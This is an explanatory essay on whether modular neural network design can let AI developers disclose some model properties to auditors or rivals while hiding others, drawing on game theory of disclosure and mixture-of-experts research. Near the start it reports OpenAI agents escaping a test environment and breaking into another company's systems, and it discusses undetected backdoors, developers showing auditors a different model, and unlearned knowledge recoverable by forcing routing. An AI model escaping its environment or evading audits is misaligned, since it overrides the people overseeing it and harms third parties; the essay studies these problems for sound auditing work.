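# Modular network design and partial disclosure of AI model properties

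## What partial disclosure means and what it requires

Partial disclosure means letting another party verify some properties of an AI model while keeping others secret. A developer might want to show a regulator that its model cannot help with a certain kind of weapon, or show a competitor that the model can do a certain kind of work, without handing over a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Modular design might make this easier. If engineers build the network from parts they can run, remove or replace separately, they may be able to open one part to inspection and keep the others closed.

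In September 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. One person who knew of past dealings with the labs said that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

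*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how such a dispute ended in one serious case. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. An arrangement like this protects the developer's secrets well but leaves everyone else little to check.

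### The parts of a network

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading general-purpose models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Researchers call these lists, as they change from layer to layer, the residual stream.

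Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention block moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can take in something from a noun several words earlier. An MLP block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's numbers separately, transforming them and often retrieving stored facts. Both blocks read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as an equation, which in words comes to:

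stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream equals the original input plus everything the components so far have added. Modular disclosure is conceivable because this sum has separate terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of methods for studying a model's internals, describes the result as "relatively independent computational paths". The paths are only relatively independent because each block's input includes what earlier blocks have added, so changing one term alters the later ones.

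During training, an algorithm has the network predict the next token of a text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The training loss measures this error. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. A low loss on virology papers is therefore indirect evidence of virology knowledge. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a narrower set of data. Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what the rest can do alone, usually by setting that part's weights to zero or its activations (the numbers it outputs) to their mean.

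### Disclosing a property and disclosing a component

Property disclosure reveals a fact about a model, such as a test result, and hands over no weights. Component disclosure hands over part of the network itself for inspection. A developer can do either without the other, as a small experimental model makes plain. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a network of some 800 million weights with a core, meaning shared weights that are always active, and four modules of about 49 million weights each. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. (This differs from the more common mixture of experts, in which a learned router picks a few small subnetworks for each token.) Each module has a piece beside the core's MLP block in every layer, and a switch determines whether it contributes:

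layer output = core output + s₁ × virology output + s₂ × cybersecurity output + …

where every s is 0 or 1. With the virology switch at 0, the developer could let an auditor measure the loss on a set of virology papers and take the figure home. The auditor would then know something about the model and possess none of it. Alternatively, the developer could send the auditor the 49 million weights of the virology module and nothing else. Now the auditor would possess a real piece of the network and know next to nothing about what the model can do, because the module works on numbers that the core supplies, and the core has stayed behind.

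Most outside evaluation today is property disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists black-box access as the typical arrangement, in which evaluators send the model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights or activations. Evaluators can also keep their prompts secret from the developer. In a pilot reported in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), evaluators ran part of a private safety benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The test ran inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that keeps a computation secret and signs a statement of which program ran. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

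Although property disclosure works well, there is still reason to want components, because a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Inspecting a model's components might reveal some of what these tests miss.

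### An auditor and a rival

Suppose a developer has a model with a core, a virology module and a cybersecurity module. It wants to prove to an auditor that the model it sells lacks virology knowledge. It also wants to prove to a rival developer that its model can find software flaws of a stated difficulty, without revealing the weights that give it this ability.

The auditor has good reason to doubt the virology claim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the human-expert reference of 31%. Such tests measure knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out an attack, but they suggest that a capable general model would lack virology knowledge only if someone had engineered it that way. The *International AI Safety Report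 2026* records that several developers have already released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

The claim to the rival can use an existing scale of difficulty. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source software projects and graded the worst crash each model could produce, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets. A developer might want a rival to believe a statement such as "Our model reaches tier 5 on patched software."

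One convincing demonstration establishes that a model can find a flaw, but to show that a model lacks a capability, an auditor has to check that the capability stays absent under elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out, by prompting or fine-tuning, a capability that a model does not show by default. Roland and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from the removed field, about half a million tokens. They say that this represents a limited adversary, and that they expect partial recovery with much more data, even in a model that never saw the field in training. "Lacks virology knowledge" can therefore only mean that the knowledge does not appear under a stated amount of elicitation, and the auditor and the developer have to agree on the amount.

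### The five conditions

This kind of disclosure first requires the property to be located in an identifiable part of the network. If the virology knowledge is in the virology module, the developer can ablate the module and the auditor can examine what remains. But if much of it is in the core, which learned it from general biology, the ablated model will still answer the auditor's questions and the proof fails. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

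The ability to find software flaws may be even harder to locate within a model. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find flaws; the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A capability that develops this way may not have a separate part of the model to itself, in which case the developer would have to show the rival the whole model. The cybersecurity module in the experiment by Roland and colleagues is a weak counterexample because they trained it on research papers and measured how well it predicted such papers, a very different task from breaking into patched software.

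*Closure* means that the hidden part of the network cannot overturn what the disclosed part shows. If the auditor tests the model with the virology module off and finds nothing, the developer still has the module. When Roland and colleagues turned a module's contribution up from zero to one, its capability returned to the level of an ordinary model, and performance on everything else did not change. This appeals to a company that wants to serve vetted virologists and the general public from one network, but it also means that the auditor's result holds for only one setting, which the developer can change. The rival faces a similar problem because the residual stream is a sum. If the inspected component adds a list of numbers to the stream, a later, hidden component can subtract the same list. The rival would then have studied an impressive flaw-finding component that contributes nothing to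 what the model does, and might make concessions in response to a bluff.

Partial disclosure also requires *secrecy*, meaning that the disclosed part must not give away the rest. Good location makes secrecy harder to maintain, because the more completely the flaw-finding skill sits in one module, the more a rival gains by receiving that module. Offering the rival queries instead of weights is safer, but Goyal and colleagues point to earlier work in which people with only query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted training data, or trained a copycat on the answers. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) sets the ideal that an audit should release results for the agreed properties "and nothing else". Its own system hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which a rival might value a good deal.

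Evidence can also leak information. Showing a rival a working attack on patched software proves the skill but also gives the rival the attack. Carlini and colleagues faced a similar problem because over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. For some of these, they published a commitment, a short cryptographic value that makes any later change to a hidden document detectable, and promised to release the documents once the flaws were fixed. Until then, readers have only the promise, but Anthropic cannot swap in a better document without being detected.

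Partial disclosure also requires *authenticity*, meaning that the part shown must be the part in use. A dishonest developer could train a second model without virology papers, give that one to the auditor and sell the first. A smaller deception appears in one of the audit tasks that Goyal and colleagues simulate, where the developer answers a query with the model's genuine response to a different input and the auditor must detect the switch. Publishing a digest of the model, a fingerprint computed from its file, does not prove authenticity on its own. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that an outsider who cannot see a proprietary program can confirm that a program with the right digest is running, but learns nothing from the digest about how it behaves. The auditor needs a link from the test result to the digest and another from the digest to the model that customers use.

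Finally, the developer needs an *incentive* to disclose. Proof of tier 5 might win it better terms from its rival, but might also show the rival which line of research works. A developer that fears the second outcome will not disclose, however good the technology for proving it. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives a military example, the setting game theorists have studied most. A country may be willing to prove its strength if it can do so without revealing the secret weapon behind it, though Clifton adds that limiting the disclosure in this way may be difficult.

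A poor incentive tends to make a developer disclose selectively to the auditor rather than stay silent. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and present only the favourable ones. A virology certificate obtained this way would be genuine but might mean very little, so it is better for the auditor to prescribe the test in advance than to accept whichever result the developer presents.

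Modular design directly affects location, closure and secrecy, which depend on where a network keeps its knowledge and how its parts affect one another. Engineers can influence both through architecture and training. Authenticity and incentive need other means. However cleanly a network is divided, a developer could show it to an auditor and serve customers a different one, and ruling that out requires hardware or cryptography. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would verify that an evaluation ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) considers an insurer that must show an auditor that its claims model is accurate while keeping the model hidden. The insurer could use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything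 else. Modularity can help a little with incentive by giving the developer something it can hold back, but whether disclosure benefits the developer depends mostly on the law, on contracts, and on what the other side will do with what it learns.

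## Why a developer may reveal one fact only if it can withhold another

Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory of when disclosing information is beneficial in the 1980s and 1990s, studying salesmen and states rather than AI developers. They found that parties who can prove facts will often disclose them voluntarily, but may not if disclosing one fact also reveals another.

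### Private information as a cause of war

War is expensive, so two states that could foresee its result should both prefer to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100, and war would cost each $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

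Fearon argues that two rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Both would gain by pooling what they know, so something must be stopping them. Talking alone does not solve the problem. If state A seizes less territory when state B sounds more willing to fight, B will sound willing whatever its real intentions, and A will learn nothing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

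A state may also hide information that shows its strength. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Telling Russia this might have won concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe a claim without evidence, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A developer whose model is very good at finding flaws is in a similar position if the only convincing evidence of that skill also shows how the developer achieved it.

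### Why silence counts as bad news

The analysis changes when one side can prove what it says. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has data about a product's quality. He may conceal data but cannot falsify them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. The buyer chooses how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. The economist Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

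Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, with every level equally likely, and at first every salesman keeps quiet. The buyer assumes the average, 5.5, so a salesman whose product is a 10 does better by proving it. Once those salesmen have done so, silence means a quality between 1 and 9. The buyer's estimate drops to 5, which gives salesmen with a 9 even more reason to speak. This continues down the scale until only salesmen with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, and the buyer can infer that a silent salesman has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

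Milgrom's proof is shorter. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, a salesman who withholds something must do at least as well as if he had revealed everything. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if none are too low, they must all be right. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

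The same logic applies to armies. Clifton explains that the strongest state proves its strength so that weaker opponents will give in without a fight. The next strongest then has nothing to gain by hiding its own strength, and so on. An auditor could reason the same way about a model's knowledge of virology. If every developer whose model lacked that knowledge could easily prove it, the auditor could treat a refusal as an admission that the model has it.

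### When unravelling fails

An auditor often cannot tell when a developer is holding something back, whereas Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is. A developer that presents no virology results may never have run the test, or may have run it and disliked the outcome. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) lists known reasons for unravelling to fail, including uncertainty about whether a party can prove anything and the possibility that disclosure is itself costly.

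Limited attention can also lead to selective disclosure. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. An auditor with a few days on site is in much the same position if the developer chooses what to show.

How much a seller discloses also depends on how finely the buyer can respond. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when a buyer can only buy or not buy, the best sellers may not mind being mistaken for somewhat worse ones, as long as the buyer still buys. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. In its simplest form, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes the seller's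 most profitable package only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. Every seller above 0.5 proves only that its quality is above 0.5. These sellers have an average quality of 0.75, so she takes the package from all of them, although she would have refused it from half of them had she known their exact quality. There is also an equilibrium with full disclosure, but the parties won't necessarily end up in it. A regulator that can only approve or refuse a model is in a similar position to this buyer, so it has reason to demand the exact test score instead of proof that the model passed some threshold.

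### Strength and a weak point

Unravelling can also fail because proving one fact reveals another. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). Country A proposes how to divide a territory worth 1, and country B either accepts or fights. Only B knows whether its army is strong or weak, and which of two places is its weak point. A can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. A would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so with even odds it attacks neither place. But if B admits inspectors to assess its army, they will also learn where the weak point is.

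Suppose a strong B wins a war with probability 0.8 and a weak B with probability 0.3, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.7 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and B accepts any offer that matches this. A can offer 0.7, which B will accept in either case, and keep 0.3. Or it can offer 0.2. A weak B accepts this and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.1 (a 0.2 chance of winning, less the cost of war). If q is the probability that B is strong, the low offer is better for A when

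0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q > 0.3

which is true whenever q is below 5/7, or about 71%. At even odds, the low offer is worth 0.45 to A and leads to war half the time. A is not miscalculating here. It accepts a risk of war in return for a larger share if B turns out to be weak, which Slantchev and Tarar call the risk-return trade-off. In general, the threshold is the gap between B's two chances of winning, divided by that gap plus both sides' costs of war. The cheaper war is, the more readily A gambles.

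A war against a strong B destroys 0.2, which the two countries could save if B proved its strength. Whether B wants to prove it depends on how they would share the 0.2. In the original model, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so once A knows that B is strong, it offers exactly the 0.7 that B would get from war. B gains nothing from the inspection, so it will refuse if exposing the weak point would do it even a little harm. If the countries instead split the 0.2 equally, a strong B gets 0.8, so it admits the inspectors if it would lose less than 0.1 by exposing the weak point. If it would lose 0.15 from an attack there, it would end up with 0.65, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for 0.7.

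The weak point also makes B's silence harder to interpret. If strength were B's only secret, every strong B would prove its strength, A would know that a silent B was weak, and the weak B would accept the offer of 0.2, so no one would fight. But a strong B with a weak point to protect also has a reason to refuse inspection, so A cannot tell a silent strong B from a weak one and goes back to gambling. Unravelling works again if B can reveal its strength alone, but Clifton warns that such limited disclosure may be difficult.

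DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI systems may face the same problem. If an AI can prove something about itself only by sharing all the parameters of a network that lacks cleanly separated modules, it risks exposing information that others can exploit. A human developer faces a similar choice. Suppose that the developer gains 0.1 by proving its model's skill, but loses 0.15 in secrets if it opens the whole model and 0.05 if it opens one module. The developer then has reason to open the module but not the whole model, because only the module's loss is smaller than the gain.

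The option of partial disclosure can help an auditor even when a developer declines it. A developer that refuses inspection today may be protecting its training methods or hiding its model's knowledge of virology, and an auditor cannot tell which. If the developer could reveal only the part of the model relevant to virology, trade secrets would no longer explain a refusal, and the auditor could again treat a refusal as evidence that the model has this knowledge.

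### Disclosure on conditions

Alternatively, B could show A everything if A first commits not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this by having each player submit a device, a rule that takes the other players' devices as input and determines whether its owner discloses its secrets to them and what its owner then does. B's device might admit inspectors only if A's device commits A to offering 0.8 to a strong B and not attacking the weak point. A's device might make that commitment only if B's device admits the inspectors. If both submit these devices and B is strong, A learns where the weak point is but cannot attack it. B gets 0.8, and A gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it would get from war.

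With such devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain. The players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them, whatever its secret, at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. To sustain an outcome, each player submits a device that discloses and cooperates if everyone else has submitted the agreed device. If one player submits something else, the others keep their secrets from that player and choose actions that hold its payoff down, so it gains nothing by deviating.

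The theorem depends on players being able to verify one another's secrets. The economist Françoise Forges had earlier proved a similar result for players who cannot do this, but it covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. In the war example, a weak B would gain by posing as a strong one, so without verification the players cannot reach a peaceful settlement that gives each type its fair share.

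Conditional disclosure can also help when there is no second secret to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms that bid for a prize and pay their bids whether they win or lose, as rivals in a research race pay for their research. Each firm knows only its own valuation of the prize, a number between 0 and 1. Disclosure is free, but in one equilibrium neither firm reveals its valuation and each bids half the square of it. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and makes an average profit of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could compare valuations and agree that the lower one stays out while the higher one bids almost nothing. The same firm would then make nearly 0.64 on average. Modular design would not help these firms, because they need to reveal the same fact that they want to hide.

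The devices in the theorem avoid circular reasoning by checking whether the other side uses one particular device, so they punish any other device, even one that behaves identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that simulate each other. With a small probability, each program discloses and cooperates without checking, which ends the chain of simulations but makes the programs slightly exploitable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the two-player construction as very similar to an earlier program by Caspar Oesterheld, which usually does whatever its opponent would do against it.

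All of these arrangements need binding commitments. After the inspection, A knows where to strike and would gain by striking, so its promise not to strike is worthless unless A cannot break it. Under partial disclosure, A never learns where the weak point is, so it doesn't need to promise anything. Contracts can provide some of this commitment between companies, but a rival's engineers cannot forget a training method they have seen, and the developer might struggle to prove that they had used it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge in the published version of their work, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment ability that the theorem assumes. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds the objection that agents would have to reveal their commitment strategies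 or source code, which may be impractical.

Conditional disclosure may require a modular design. A program's source code can contain its owner's secrets as well as its strategy, so a player that shares the code to prove its commitments may reveal those secrets before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that modular architectures might solve this by letting players reveal the code for their strategy without the code for their private information. They also propose a sealed box in which copies of two AI agents read each other's full code and report only the agreed information. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

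### When disclosure backfires

Being able to prove things can leave a party worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who does not know which. An AI adviser knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and wants whatever is best for the defender. The payoffs are as follows:

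| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It therefore launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, the attacker learns when the defender is strong and does not attack, so the defender gets 3. But the attacker now knows that a silent defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser would do better to commit in advance to saying nothing, but without that commitment it will always reveal that a strong defender is strong.

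Modular design would not prevent this harm, which comes from unravelling itself. In an audit it may not count as harm, since an audit is meant to expose a developer whose model has virology knowledge. It is more worrying between rivals, because once leading developers can prove their strength, a developer that stays silent reveals that it is behind and may face demands it would otherwise have escaped.

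In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, partial disclosure helps the defender more than full disclosure or silence. There are four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender wins if it knows which situation it is in, and in the other two the attacker wins if it knows. If the adviser publicly announces the situation every time, each side wins half the time, which is no better for the defender than hearing nothing. If the adviser announces only the two situations that favour the defender, the defender wins in both of those and half the time in the others, or three quarters of the time overall. Mattsson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that finding the best policy of this kind can be computationally intractable, even in a restricted class of security games.

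Clifton has a more general worry about making AI systems better at disclosure and commitment. Perfect disclosure and commitment might eliminate the conflicts that private information causes, but small improvements could make conflict worse. For example, an actor whose threats have become more credible may commit to carrying them out more often. Commitments can also be incompatible. In the war example, both sides prefer peace to war if a strong B receives anything between 0.7 and 0.9. But if B has committed to accept no less than 0.85, and A to offer no more than 0.75, they will fight even though A knows how strong B is. The folk theorem does not determine which of the many peaceful splits they should choose.

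Disclosure may also fail to prevent war when the dispute is about future strength. Clifton describes a country that expects its rival to become much more powerful and is tempted to attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute even more than private information to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that proves it is about to pull ahead may win concessions, but it may also convince its rival to attack first.

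## When a network counts as modular: experts and how they specialise

A developer can open one module and keep the rest closed only if its network is modular in a way that suits this purpose, but researchers use "modular" to mean several different things. An early version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, in that everyone agrees it matters but nobody can say exactly what it is. Three meanings are relevant to partial disclosure.

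A network is *separate by construction* if its weights fall into distinct blocks that an engineer can identify. It is *separate by function* if each block does a job that people can name, such as recalling facts about viruses, and no other block does that job. A block is *usable alone* if it still does its job without the other blocks.

Researchers often conflate the last two. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes functional specialisation as the extent to which a subnetwork can do a subtask independently. But a block can specialise in a subtask without being able to do it alone. The virology module that Roland and colleagues trained, for example, cannot work without the core. A block can also answer virology questions well alone while another block, which nobody has examined, can answer them too.

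The location condition requires separation by function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an ideal network in which every subtask is necessary for good overall performance and each group of neurons carries out a single subtask that no other group performs. In such a network, switching off the virology group would remove all virology knowledge and leave the rest of the product undamaged.

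Component disclosure requires a block that is usable alone, because a rival learns little from a module that it cannot run.

### Separate weights without separate jobs

The easiest kind of separation to impose is separation by construction, and one might hope that the others would follow from it. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested this. They divided the neurons on either side of a layer into clusters and measured

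clusterability = sum of squared weights inside clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

A value of 1 means no connections run between clusters. With two clusters, a random division gives about 0.5. An algorithm that searched for a good division of an ordinary image classifier reached only 0.6, so ordinary training had left the parts heavily interconnected.

They then trained networks to minimise

loss = cross-entropy − λ × clusterability

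where λ sets how much separation counts relative to accuracy. This separated the weights as intended. A one-layer transformer learned a simple arithmetic task perfectly with every component fully divided.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters had specialised in different tasks. They switched off all but one cluster to see whether it was sufficient for a task, and switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In a classifier of small photographs, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters in an ordinary classifier also specialised in particular labels, so the special training does not explain the specialisation. They also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model from Google, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the new loss, and the modular version performed worse. The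 clusters were not usable alone either, since a modular GPT-2 got 80% of the test items wrong when only one cluster in a layer was active.

The separation did make the image classifiers easier to study. A circuit is the small set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour, and the researchers looked for circuits by deleting connections until only the ones that mattered for a given label remained. In the ordinary classifier these circuits had on average 61% more weights than in the modular one. The new loss had penalised only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so it must have reorganised the circuits and not merely trimmed them. An inspector would have less to read, although nobody has shown the same effect in a language model with this method. (Training a network with most of its weights at zero takes the idea much further.)

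In the published version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used a toy network in which they could control exactly how strongly two modules were connected. The modules took on separate functions only when the features of the environment were themselves separable, and were more likely to do so when the network was very short of resources. In the early version, they also reported that only extreme structural separation produced specialisation. These results are discouraging for the virology claim, because virology overlaps so much with the rest of biology.

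### How a mixture of experts works

Many of the largest language models already consist of separate blocks. In a mixture of experts, several small MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP block in each layer, while all tokens still share the attention blocks. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives 8 to 128 experts per layer as typical, and some recent models have hundreds. Developers like the design because it takes less compute to run. A model can have a great many weights and use only a few per cent of them on each token.

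A router decides which ones. It is a small matrix with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the token's list of numbers, x, gives each expert a score. The layer then turns the scores into probabilities and runs the k experts with the highest:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all experts

layer output = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x), and the other two experts do no work on this token.

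Left to itself, a router tends to send everything to a few favourites, and the remaining experts learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss:

penalty = number of experts × sum of fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If two experts share the tokens equally, the penalty is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 2.

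### What the experts specialise in

In standard models, the subnetworks called "experts" mostly don't divide work by subject, such as medicine or law, although the name suggests they do. If they did, a developer could locate virology knowledge by watching where the router sends virology papers.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by which experts a standard model sent them to. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Texts as different as a virology paper and a recipe contain all of these, so the model ends up using most or all of its experts over the course of any task.

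Lasy and colleagues found more meaning in the routing, but a typical expert was still chosen for text on many unrelated topics. For each expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, they identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted whether the router would choose that expert. They sorted these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features covered 11.3 groups on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were spread by chance.

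Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. The second is that load balancing works against specialisation by subject. When a training batch contains only a few documents, most of them may be about medicine, and the load-balancing penalty then pushes the router to spread the medical tokens over all the experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we should not expect a router's divisions to match human ones without an explicit training objective.

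That may be too pessimistic. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed to the layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and took the top 6.25%. Two text samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. Some neurons ranked in the top 6.25% for just one domain, and 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of these neurons.

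So models are organised by subject to some extent, but the boundaries between subjects do not match the boundaries between experts. If a developer tried to remove medicine from a model by removing the most medical experts, the model would also get worse in the other domains that use those experts. Between a sixth and a third of the purely medical neurons would remain in other experts, along with many that medicine shares with other subjects.

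*GRIP* (2026), which proposes a way to remove knowledge from existing mixtures of experts, describes a similar problem in which changing one expert leaves hazardous knowledge in the other experts that the same text activates. It also describes a less obvious failure. The router may respond to the changes by picking different experts, so the original ones keep the knowledge but are no longer selected for the relevant questions. An auditor who could only read the model's answers might conclude that the removal had worked, but anyone able to force the router's choice could bring the knowledge back.

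Standard mixtures of experts are therefore separate by construction, but not in either of the other two ways. Their experts also fail as standalone parts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model's exam score fell by about 10 percentage points, and when they kept an eighth, it fell by about 15. The full model scored about 42% on these exams, and guessing would give 25%.

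### EMO: experts that work in groups

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to fix this without giving the model subject labels. They rely on each document usually being about one subject. If all the tokens in a document must share a limited pool of experts, then documents on similar subjects should come to use similar pools.

During training, the router first computes its probabilities for every token in the document as usual. It then averages them:

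pool = the d experts with the highest average pᵢ over all tokens in the document

For each token, the model sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. It then processes the token with the top k experts from the pool. In the example with four experts, suppose the document's pool contains experts 1 and 3. Expert 2 suits this token better than expert 3 but is outside the pool, so the output becomes 0.88 × E₁(x) + 0.12 × E₃(x).

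The pool size d determines how strict this is. If d equals k, every token in the document must use the same experts. If d equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary mixture. When Wang and colleagues fixed d at 32 in a small trial, the model did well with 32 experts but poorly with other numbers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, it scored 36.6% with 32 experts and only 33.6% with all 128. They therefore drew d at random for each document, between k and the total. The new version scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

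Load balancing also had to change. When the penalty was computed over a few documents at a time, it encouraged each document's tokens to spread across more experts while the pool restricted them to a shared set, and this conflict made training unstable. Computing the penalty over many documents removes most of the conflict, because different documents can use different experts.

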